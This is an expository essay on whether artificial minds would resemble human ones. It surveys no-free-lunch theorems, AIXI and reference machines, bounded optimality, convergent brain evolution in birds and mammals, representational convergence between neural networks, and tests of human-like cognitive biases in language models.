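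The map shows that a being could be humanlike without being conscious, or conscious without being humanlike, but not how often either happens. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober add premises that bear on frequency. They assume that conscious beings are made entirely of matter, and think it likely that some aliens are conscious. It would then be surprising if consciousness occurred only in beings built like us, because that would give Earth's life a special place in the universe. This assumption about how typical we are gives a reason to consider some possibilities more likely than others, which counting them does not. It applies more naturally to aliens that evolved on their own than to machines that people designed, and Schwitzgebel and Pober see no good evidence that present AI is conscious.

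How much human-like behavior reveals also depends on where it comes from. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of behavior changes the odds that a system is conscious by the factor

P(behavior if conscious) / P(behavior if not conscious)

Suppose a dog is three times as likely to respond to an injury in a certain way if it feels pain as if it doesn't. Seeing that response should then triple the odds that it feels pain. A language model that has learned from millions of human descriptions of pain would probably produce a convincing description whether or not it felt pain, so the description should barely change the odds. Human-likeness is therefore a worse guide for language models than for animals, because training aims directly at producing it. This conclusion depends on how the system was made and would hold even if the space of possible minds were small.

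People could ignore suffering in a system that seems nothing like them, or give moral standing to one that only imitates them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes that nobody can currently settle the question of AI consciousness, because researchers don't agree on which conditions would be sufficient for it. In the book draft *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel predicts that people will make thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is open to dispute before anyone knows the answer.

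## How many decision procedures give general intelligence

Even if the space of possible minds is enormous, it may contain only one good way to get from observations to actions. Every generally intelligent machine would then have to work much as people do, at least in areas where people reason well. If there are many good ways, a machine could match human abilities without using human methods. Theoretical results support both possibilities. One group of theorems implies that no learner is better than any other, while other work describes a single ideal agent that does better on average than any alternative.

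### Why no learner is best everywhere

A box has a lamp and three buttons, A, B and C. Each button either lights the lamp or doesn't, so the box could follow any of eight rules. Someone presses A and then B, and both light the lamp. That leaves two rules, one in which C also lights it and one in which C doesn't.

A learner that expects patterns to continue will predict that C lights the lamp, and a contrary learner will predict that it doesn't. Each is right under one of the two remaining rules. The same is true whatever A and B do, so each learner is right about C under exactly four of the eight rules, which is no better than flipping a coin does on average.

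Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof of the general result. If every rule is equally likely, the share of wrong answers that any learner can expect on cases outside its training data is

(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. That is half for yes-or-no labels and nine-tenths for the ten digits, the same as for random guessing. Results of this kind go by the name of no-free-lunch theorems. People often cite them to argue that there can be no general-purpose learner, and that each kind of problem needs a method of its own.

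The problem is the assumption that every rule is equally likely. This amounts to choosing each label by a coin flip, so past observations give no evidence about what comes next. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

Real data have far more structure than random data. One way to measure structure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A very short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints a million coin flips almost certainly has to contain nearly the whole list. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

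In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested whether real labels resemble coin flips. They used trained networks to compress the labels of two image collections and found the labels far more compressible than coin flips would be. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into pictures and trained networks designed for vision on them. The networks generalized even though the pictures looked nothing like photographs.

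The team also found that GPT-3 gives higher probability to number sequences with simple rules. Untrained language models with random weights did the same. So at least part of a language model's bias toward simple patterns comes from its design and doesn't depend on human text.

A preference for simple rules doesn't guarantee success. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that has to classify the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, where the right answer is always the number's first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight, which all start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", and it will get the other eight wrong. If the training cases were picked at random, it would very likely find the right rule.

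One learner can therefore handle many kinds of problem, provided that the problems have simple patterns and the training data are broad enough to reveal them. It can even contain specialists, since Goldblum and colleagues show that a program can try many learning algorithms, keep whichever best predicts data it has held back, and lose little from the extra search.

### An ideal agent with unlimited computation

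If computation were free, there would be a candidate for the best decision procedure of all. Ray Solomonoff worked out how it would predict, in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to action in 2000. Hutter's agent, AIXI, works roughly as follows:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. It gives each program a starting weight, which halves with every extra bit of length.
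3. It uses Bayes' theorem to shift weight away from programs that predicted its observations badly.
4. For each action open to it, it works out the future reward it can expect, averaged over the programs by weight. It then takes the action with the highest average.

Halving the weight for each bit is a precise version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the principle with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and continues with 58. If this formula took 30 more bits to write than "2k", it would start with about a billionth of the weight.

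They use the same weights to define intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence score. The sum runs over every environment μ that follows computable rules and never gives more than 1 unit of reward in total. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight in the sum. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

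The weights favor breadth because simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Suppose a guessing game took 5 bits to describe and chess took 500. An agent that earned a tenth of the reward in the guessing game would add about 0.003 to its score, while perfect chess would add about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, below a basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. They didn't know where a person would rank, and wondered whether the human brain might be so specialized for human senses that it wouldn't score much higher than some learning algorithms.

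AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. People may anchor partly to save mental effort, and AIXI would not have that reason because its definition sets no limit on computation. But no computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this also makes it hard to build a practical test from the formula.

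*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the definition's use of Occam's razor to weight the environments. A definition without Occam's razor still needs some other unequal weighting, because infinitely many environments, like infinitely many minds, can't all count equally.

### The choice of reference machine

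The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. For prediction alone, the choice matters little. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translator of fixed length, so the bound on the number of wrong predictions changes only by a constant.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection. In their main example, they pick any habit that a computer could follow, then construct a reference machine that gives nearly all the initial weight to one hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is normal as long as the agent keeps to the habit, but a single departure means zero reward forever.

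Suppose the superstition has 99 percent of the weight and rewards range from 0 to 1. The expected value of breaking the habit is then at most about 0.01, so AIXI will keep the habit as long as the expected value of doing so is higher than that. AIXI never finds out that the superstition is false, because while it obeys, it sees the same things whether or not the superstition is true. If the habit is a way of guessing binary digits that is right a third of the time, AIXI can be stuck with it permanently, even though flipping a coin would be right half the time.

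The choice of reference machine can bring AIXI's intelligence score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. It can also give any computable behavior, including doing nothing, nearly the highest score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a reference machine that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. More exploration would help an agent escape bad assumptions, but the exploring agent they discuss has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

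They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. It describes a family of agents rather than a single ideal, with one agent for each set of starting assumptions, much like the learners who drew from the same urn and came to expect different colors.

### Why powerful predictors are complicated

AIXI takes only a few lines to define, but it isn't computable. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a computable predictor can't be both simple and very powerful.

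For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it always gets wrong. Each digit in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then always predicts a repeat of the previous digit will get every digit of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong, even though the pattern is very easy to continue.

The program that writes such a sequence needs only the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore contain about n bits itself. Legg also proves that beyond a certain complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, no particular predictor can be proved to have this ability. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

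However, the sequences that only complicated programs can predict are extraordinarily slow to compute. One short program can eventually learn to predict any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the 50th digit, that limit is more than a thousand trillion steps. The program works by trying every program up to a maximum length, which increases as it sees more digits. By the 50th digit it needs about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 160,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. In a world whose patterns are reasonably quick to compute, a lack of computing power is therefore a more serious obstacle than the length of the program.

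### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), start from this shortage of computation. They distinguish an agent's function, what it does in response to every possible history, from the program that produces this behavior. A perfectly rational agent has the best possible function, but usually no program can compute it in time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

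They therefore look for the best program that a particular machine can run:

best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

Here M is the machine, E is the set of environments it will face, and V is the average value of the outcomes when M runs program l in them. "Argmax" means the program with the highest V. An agent that runs this program is bounded-optimal. Resource rationality applies much the same idea to human brains.

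Such a program always exists, but it can be hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they don't know which.

They do find the best program for simpler problems, such as sorting mail before the next letter arrives. One of their examples has three procedures. A quick one takes 2 seconds and gives a decision worth 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. When time runs out, the machine uses the best decision it has. The table gives the values of some programs built from these procedures.

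| Program | Deadline at 3 seconds | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The best program depends on both the deadline and the machine. With the random deadline, the medium procedure beats the slow one 0.25 to 0.21, but on a computer twice as fast, the slow one wins 0.455 to 0.375. With the random deadline on the original machine, two quite different programs tie for best. One always has some answer after 2 seconds, while the other has none until the fifth second.

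Limits on agents can even reverse what they should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would do better if both cooperated, but each gains by betraying the other. When unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can reach an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

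A single ideal can therefore have many good approximations, and the best ones for a brain and for a data center may differ. Russell and Subramanian also construct programs that meet a weaker standard of optimality whatever the deadline, which somewhat reduces the need for different designs. But that standard ignores differences in speed below some fixed factor, so many programs that differ in detail can meet it.

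### How rare rational minds are

In *Most Minds are Irrational*, David Manheim argues that almost nothing in the space of possible minds meets even the basic requirements of rationality. In his simplest example, a man would rather have a candy bar than two dollars, but will sell a candy bar he already has for one dollar. Someone could sell him a candy bar for two dollars and buy it back for one, over and over, until he ran out of money. Economists call this a money pump, and it also works on anyone with circular preferences.

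With k items there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and an agent can prefer either item in each pair. That gives 2 to the power of k(k − 1)/2 possible sets of preferences. Only k! of them put the items in a consistent order, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Consistent ones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
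| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

The arithmetic is right, but Manheim admits that the result depends on how the space is defined. If the space contained only rankings, every agent in it would be consistent. If we took whatever a program does as its goal, every program that finishes would count as rational. He also notes that people don't pick their preferences at random, and that trained systems usually score well on whatever their training rewards.

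So the argument gives little reason to expect the machines people build to be irrational. It also doesn't show that general intelligence is equally rare, because an agent can be inconsistent in places and still very capable, as people are. Manheim makes a similar point about chess, where hardly any possible player is perfect, but a strong amateur still pursues winning better than a beginner.

The table does show that consistency allows many different rankings. Ten items have more than three and a half million, and an agent with any one of them could be perfectly rational.

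### One algorithm or many in the brain

The human brain is the best-known example of general intelligence, but researchers disagree about whether it uses one procedure or many. Tooby and Cosmides argued for many, with separate mechanisms for problems such as choosing mates and detecting cheaters. In their view, a fully general mechanism would face too many possibilities to find good behavior in time, and would have no single standard of success to learn from.

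Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. Cosmides found that most people succeed when the rule concerns a social exchange and breaking it means taking a benefit without meeting the condition for it. She concluded that the mind has a mechanism for detecting cheats.

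Dan Sperber and colleagues later got people to do well with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by changing the story so that the informative cards seemed relevant. The original finding is solid evidence that people reason better about some subjects than others, but it doesn't settle which abilities are innate, because a general learner with years of experience of promises and debts might show the same pattern.

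Cannell says his single general algorithm roughly approximates Bayesian inference, and thinks results depend mainly on how much computation goes into training. He sees the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. He estimates that a brain about three times larger, a longer childhood and some adjustments multiplied total training by about ten, and that this was enough for language. He regards OpenAI's scaling of its GPT models as a successful test of this view.

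Supporters of a general algorithm also cite experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Evidently this tissue can learn to process more than one kind of input, though its basic wiring was the same in both roles, and evolution produced that wiring.

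The success of large language models shows that one general method can acquire a wide range of abilities. This counts heavily against the claim that no general mechanism could, as do the networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on data unlike anything those networks were designed for. The success of language models is much weaker evidence about brains. Scaling up one method also doesn't rule out a more efficient algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, a possibility one of Cannell's readers raised. Size alone can't explain human intelligence, since orcas appear to have more cortical neurons than people do.

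The simple version of Cannell's view has the most trouble explaining how little data people need. He estimates that a brain processes the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in 30 years, and that GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as much. He explains the difference as a trade-off, since a developer can use the same amount of computation to train a huge network on one lifetime of experience or a smaller one on many. He grants that the results differ, and wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 knew far more than any person but lacked much of an expert's skill with new problems.

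Another explanation is that evolution supplied useful assumptions, so children don't have to learn everything from data. In this compromise between the two views, the brain would be a general learner with built-in biases toward, for example, faces and voices. The remaining question would be how many of its inductive biases are specific to particular subjects.

### Counting programs, families and behaviors

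If we count programs, infinitely many give general intelligence, as Yampolskiy's added delays show. The number is finite on a machine with fixed memory, but nobody knows what it is. The mail-sorting example shows that several programs can tie for best.

Counting families of algorithms that share a method but differ in detail is more useful than counting individual algorithms. For agents with unlimited computation, the leading candidate is the family that combines Bayesian prediction with the pursuit of reward, with a different member for each reference machine. For agents with limited computation, nobody has proved how many families would work. Brains and large neural networks are the only systems known to come close to general intelligence, and they may belong to one family or two, depending on how similar their inner workings are.

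Ability makes systems agree more in their behavior than in any other respect. Suppose two systems each answer 90 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. They can disagree on at most 200 of them, and if both improve to 99 percent, on at most 20. Very capable systems therefore have to give mostly the same answers to questions that have a right answer, however they work internally. When the answer depends on what an agent wants, they can differ as much as their preferences do.

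A system's ability is a much weaker guide to its mistakes than to its correct answers. If two systems each get 90 percent of 1,000 questions right, each makes 100 errors. They could miss the same 100 questions or have no missed questions in common. If their errors were unrelated, they would both miss about ten of the same questions by chance.

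## Whether separately formed brains and networks converge

If only a few designs give general intelligence, minds that form separately should end up resembling each other. Biologists can test this by comparing brains from different lineages, and engineers can test it by comparing networks that learned from different data. Similarities are weaker evidence the more ancestry or training data the systems share, because they may come from that shared source.

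### Crows, apes and octopuses

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. Crows and apes are a promising example, because both make and use tools although their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* says that some birds rival mammals in abilities including abstract number skills, causal reasoning and anticipation of the future.

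Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Their last common ancestor with apes and crows lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal. Octopuses can open jars and find their way through mazes, although more than half of their neurons are in their arms.

Octopus and human eyes evolved separately and converged only in part. Both have a lens that focuses light onto a retina. In human eyes, the nerve fibers run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no such blind spot because their nerve fibers run behind the retina. A machine could likewise develop a human ability without the errors that come with it in people, if those errors depend on how the ability was built.

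### Bird and mammal circuits

Birds and mammals are the easiest distant relatives to compare in detail. In both groups, advanced perception and thought depend heavily on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers. *Molecular biology of serotonergic systems in avian brains* explains that the bird pallium instead consists mostly of clusters of neurons, and that biologists have long disputed which bird regions correspond to which mammalian ones.

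Some of the wiring is still similar. In both birds and mammals, the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, sends sensory signals to specialized areas of the pallium. In *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used viruses to trace the connections between two visual areas in pigeons. The connections ran both ways but were stronger in one direction. Visual areas in the mammalian cortex also exchange signals in both directions.

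Three studies published in *Science* in 2025 examined whether such circuits were inherited from a common ancestor or evolved separately. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice, recording when and where the neurons of known sensory circuits form and which genes they use. They found that neurons with corresponding roles form at different times and in different brain regions, and that their gene activity diverges early in development. The team concluded that birds and mammals probably evolved their higher sensory processing separately.

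Zaremba and colleagues compared the cell types of the chicken pallium with those of mice and reptiles. Most inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, have counterparts in all these animals. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged outside the regions related to the hippocampus. Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control genes in each cell type and found a similar contrast. They also found that excitatory neurons in one bird region, the mesopallium, still resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

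The function and part of the wiring therefore converged, while many of the cells and their embryonic origins remained different. Earlier genetic work is consistent with this. *From sauropsids to mammals and back* compared 5,130 genes in chickens and mice and found a weak but statistically significant similarity between a bird region called the nidopallium and layer IV of the mouse cortex, which have similar roles but develop very differently. *Molecular and cellular evolution of the amygdala across species* reports that chickens and mice share the broad classes of cell in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, but that individual cell types tend to group by species.

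Birds and mammals, however, inherited genes and a basic brain from a common ancestor. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, describe chicken neurons that use counterparts of the genes that mark particular layers of the mammalian cortex. But Fujita, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues*, found that the counterparts of deep-layer genes have divergent patterns of activity in chicks. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* discusses the possibility that separate regions of the bird brain came to use the same developmental programs independently. Similar circuits may evolve easily from the same genes and ancestral brain, in which case finding them in both birds and mammals would tell us little about a mind that started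 with neither.

### Comparing networks

As with the relative representations described earlier, researchers compare the relations between items instead of the numbers themselves. A common measure looks at nearest neighbors. Suppose that a vision model processes 1,024 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For a photograph of a lighthouse, one finds the ten photographs that the vision model represents most similarly, and then the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to the lighthouse's caption. The score is the share of neighbors that match, averaged over all the items:

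score = average of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A(i) and B(i) are the two models' sets of neighbors for item i, and k is the number of neighbors in each set. Identical sets give a score of 1, and unrelated models score about 0.01 with ten neighbors and 1,024 items.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks learn to model the world that casts them.

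Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while the representations of weak models varied more. Better language models also had representations closer to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues expect this convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, large networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

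They also give a mathematical argument, for learners that pick up which observations tend to occur together. With enough data, such a learner represents a and b with a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant. If umbrellas and wet streets occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one description. Umbrellas and wet streets then occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so both learners end up with the same similarities. Colors provide some support for this. Models of text and a calculation from nearby pixels in photographs both arranged colors roughly as people perceive them.

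Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. One photograph can have many different captions, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their highest alignment score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16. They leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect score is noise or a real difference.

### What survives the corrections

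Large networks can look similar by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that several similarity measures give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and that these scores rise with the number of coordinates a network uses. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, so the best match can score high by chance.

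To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbor measure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are.

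In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbors. They connected all the items in each network's representation using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. More capable models shared more links. When the team also required the lengths of the links to match, the agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened.

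*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection, that 1,024 items are too few. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree because there is no closer match. With millions of items, the vision model's nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose, and the language model's might be a caption about a car of the same make. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

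Agreement did hold up when the number of neighbors was set at 1 percent of the collection. But with 15 million items, that means 150,000 neighbors, so the models agree mainly about broad categories. More detailed captions brought the two kinds of model closer, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail isn't the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the trend Huh's team reported, at least when their ability is measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning.

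Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the captions are partly responsible. Across 21 language models, the correlation between score on a knowledge test and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. It was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 after the team cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with similarity.

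The detailed captions also raised the best scores between a vision model and a language model above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These comparisons used 1,024 items and ten neighbors, so they are better evidence for the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept than for the fine agreement they dispute. About 100 dimensions captured most of what the models shared, although the language models used between 1,536 and 5,120. This fits Pope's expectation that networks have much simpler structure than their size suggests, but those 100 dimensions leave out the differences between the models.

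Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text seem to converge, but only on an outline of how things are related. Even a close match wouldn't establish that they had converged on reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of data share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation.

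Agreement about which things are similar is also weak evidence that two systems make decisions the same way. Two doctors can agree on which diseases resemble each other even if one of them settles on a diagnosis too early. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reproduce the biases in training data more accurately and exaggerate them less, but they don't expect convergence to remove those biases.

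### Human-like concepts

Networks could converge on one another without converging on people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 language models with people directly. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. The team used each model's answers to map the objects, then measured how much of a human map the model's map could account for after rotation and rescaling. The human map came from 4.7 million judgments by more than 12,000 people.

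The table shows how several features of the models related to their match with people, first separately and then in a regression that included all the features.

| Feature of the model | On its own | With the other features held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Better match | 0.13 |
| Size of the representation passed between layers | Correlation of 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Width of the processing units within layers | Correlation of 0.40 | 0.049 |
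| Length of text the model can handle | Correlation of 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of weights | Correlation of 0.45 | No significant effect |
| Number of attention heads, which select relevant input | Correlation of 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | No significant effect | −0.102 |

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, possibly because learning from answers people prefer makes a model's concepts more human. Tuned models may also answer the questions better, so their maps contain less noise. The paper's abstract also names larger attention heads as a strong predictor, but the regression doesn't support that.

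The negative result for images fits poorly with the idea that richer data lead all learners to the same picture of the world, though the set included few models trained on images. More capable models were also not always more human-like. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on a reasoning benchmark, while FastText, a much smaller and older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well. All these results are correlations, and nobody trained models that differed in only one feature.

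How human-like a model's concepts look also depends on the task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), the structure of a model's concepts changed depending on whether it listed features, chose the more similar of two items or rated pairs. The structure was much more consistent in people, with each map of human concepts accounting for most of the variation in the others. The models in that study are old, but a human-like result on one task still doesn't show that a model has human-like concepts in general.

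### Years near and far

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for a human pattern in how models represent time. According to the Weber–Fechner law, people notice proportional differences more than absolute ones, so an extra candle makes more difference in a dark room than in a bright one. The team asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They then tested whether distance in time depends on the logarithm of how far each year is from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the predicted distance is

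d(i, j) = | log |R − i| − log |R − j| |

If R is 2025, then 2015 and 2005 are 10 and 20 years away, while 1825 and 1625 are 200 and 400 years away. The logarithmic distance within each pair is log 2, even though the second pair is 20 times as far apart in years.

This formula predicted the ratings of most models better than two alternatives did, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. The team fixed R at 2025 because fitting it to the data generally gave uninterpretable results. A separate method found a fairly clear reference year in only five models, and those years ranged from 2010 to 2024. The study compared the models with a general law, not with people's ratings of the same years.

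Human writing may explain much of the resemblance. Li and colleagues found that years in the distant past and future were already bunched together in three separate systems that turn text into numbers. People write a great deal about recent years and little about 2400, so a learner has less information for telling 2400 from 2410. The team also found groups of units inside the models whose activity roughly followed a logarithmic pattern, as some biological neurons do. They attribute the result to both the text and the networks.

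Li and colleagues think the same process of building an internal picture of the world could also produce "alien cognitive frameworks" that people can't predict, because models still differ from people in their makeup and experience. They therefore don't take the resemblance so far as a sign that models will go on becoming more human.

### What a clean test would need

None of these systems formed in isolation. People took the photographs, chose their subjects and wrote the captions. Most of the networks also share an architecture, and the language models share a training objective. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, and that designs suited to the available hardware are more likely to succeed. Networks could therefore converge on human-like representations even if very different ones would work just as well.

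A clean test would vary the data, the architecture and the training objective separately, and compare networks that were equally capable. Some of the data should come from sources that people didn't select, such as randomly placed sensors or a simulated world with different physics. If networks resembled one another only when they shared data, the data would be the likely cause. If the resemblance persisted when the data, architecture and objective all differed, that would be much better evidence that few designs work.

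The researchers would also need large collections of items, a correction for chance, and several measures chosen in advance. To learn about biases, they would have to compare the networks' mistakes as well as their representations, because systems that share a solution can have different flaws, as the two kinds of eye do.

Biologists can't arrange such a test. All known animals share ancestors, basic chemistry, and the same planet's gravity and sunlight. Even octopuses, which are among the most independent cases available, think with neurons. Intelligent life with a separate origin would be far better evidence, but nobody has found any.

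## What tests of language models show about human-like biases

Language models can take the tests that psychologists give to people, so researchers can compare model and human errors directly, and they have done so for dozens of biases. Some human errors appear in nearly every model, while others have faded or reversed. A few biases appear in models but not in people.

### Scoring a bias

Tversky and Kahneman found anchoring by comparing groups who had seen the wheel of fortune stop at different numbers. Tests of language models usually compare two versions of a prompt. The control version describes a decision, and the treatment version adds a detail that shouldn't affect it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a marketing manager deciding how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The options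 run from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. In the treatment version, the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent.

The two answers give a score between −1 and 1. In its most common form, it is

score = k (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions, and k is either 1 or −1, depending on how the test orders its options. A positive score means that the treatment moved the model in the direction of the human error. A negative score means that it moved the model the opposite way, and zero means that the answer didn't change.

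Suppose a model answers 60 percent in one version and 30 percent in the other. The size of the score is 30/60, or 0.5. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) instead divides the 30-point difference by the length of the scale, which would give 0.3 for the same answers, so scores from the two studies can't be compared directly.

The score measures how much an irrelevant detail changes a decision, regardless of whether the decision is good. A manager who would put 90 percent of the budget into a hopeless campaign with or without that detail scores zero. When Malberg's team had a program choose options at random, its average score was about zero because its positive and negative shifts canceled out. But the average size of those shifts, ignoring sign, was 0.54, larger than for any of the real models. A large shift can be noise, so only a consistent direction is good evidence of a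 bias.

### Early results

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3 made several human-like errors in classic experiments from cognitive psychology. *CogBias* (2026) credits Jones and Steinhardt with showing human-like biases in language models in 2022.

People tend to accept invalid arguments when they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. One such argument is that all whales breathe air and all mammals breathe air, so all whales are mammals. It is invalid because the same reasoning would imply that all whales are lizards, since all lizards breathe air too. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found similar effects in language models. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, describe the resemblance between models and people in studies of this kind as suggestive.

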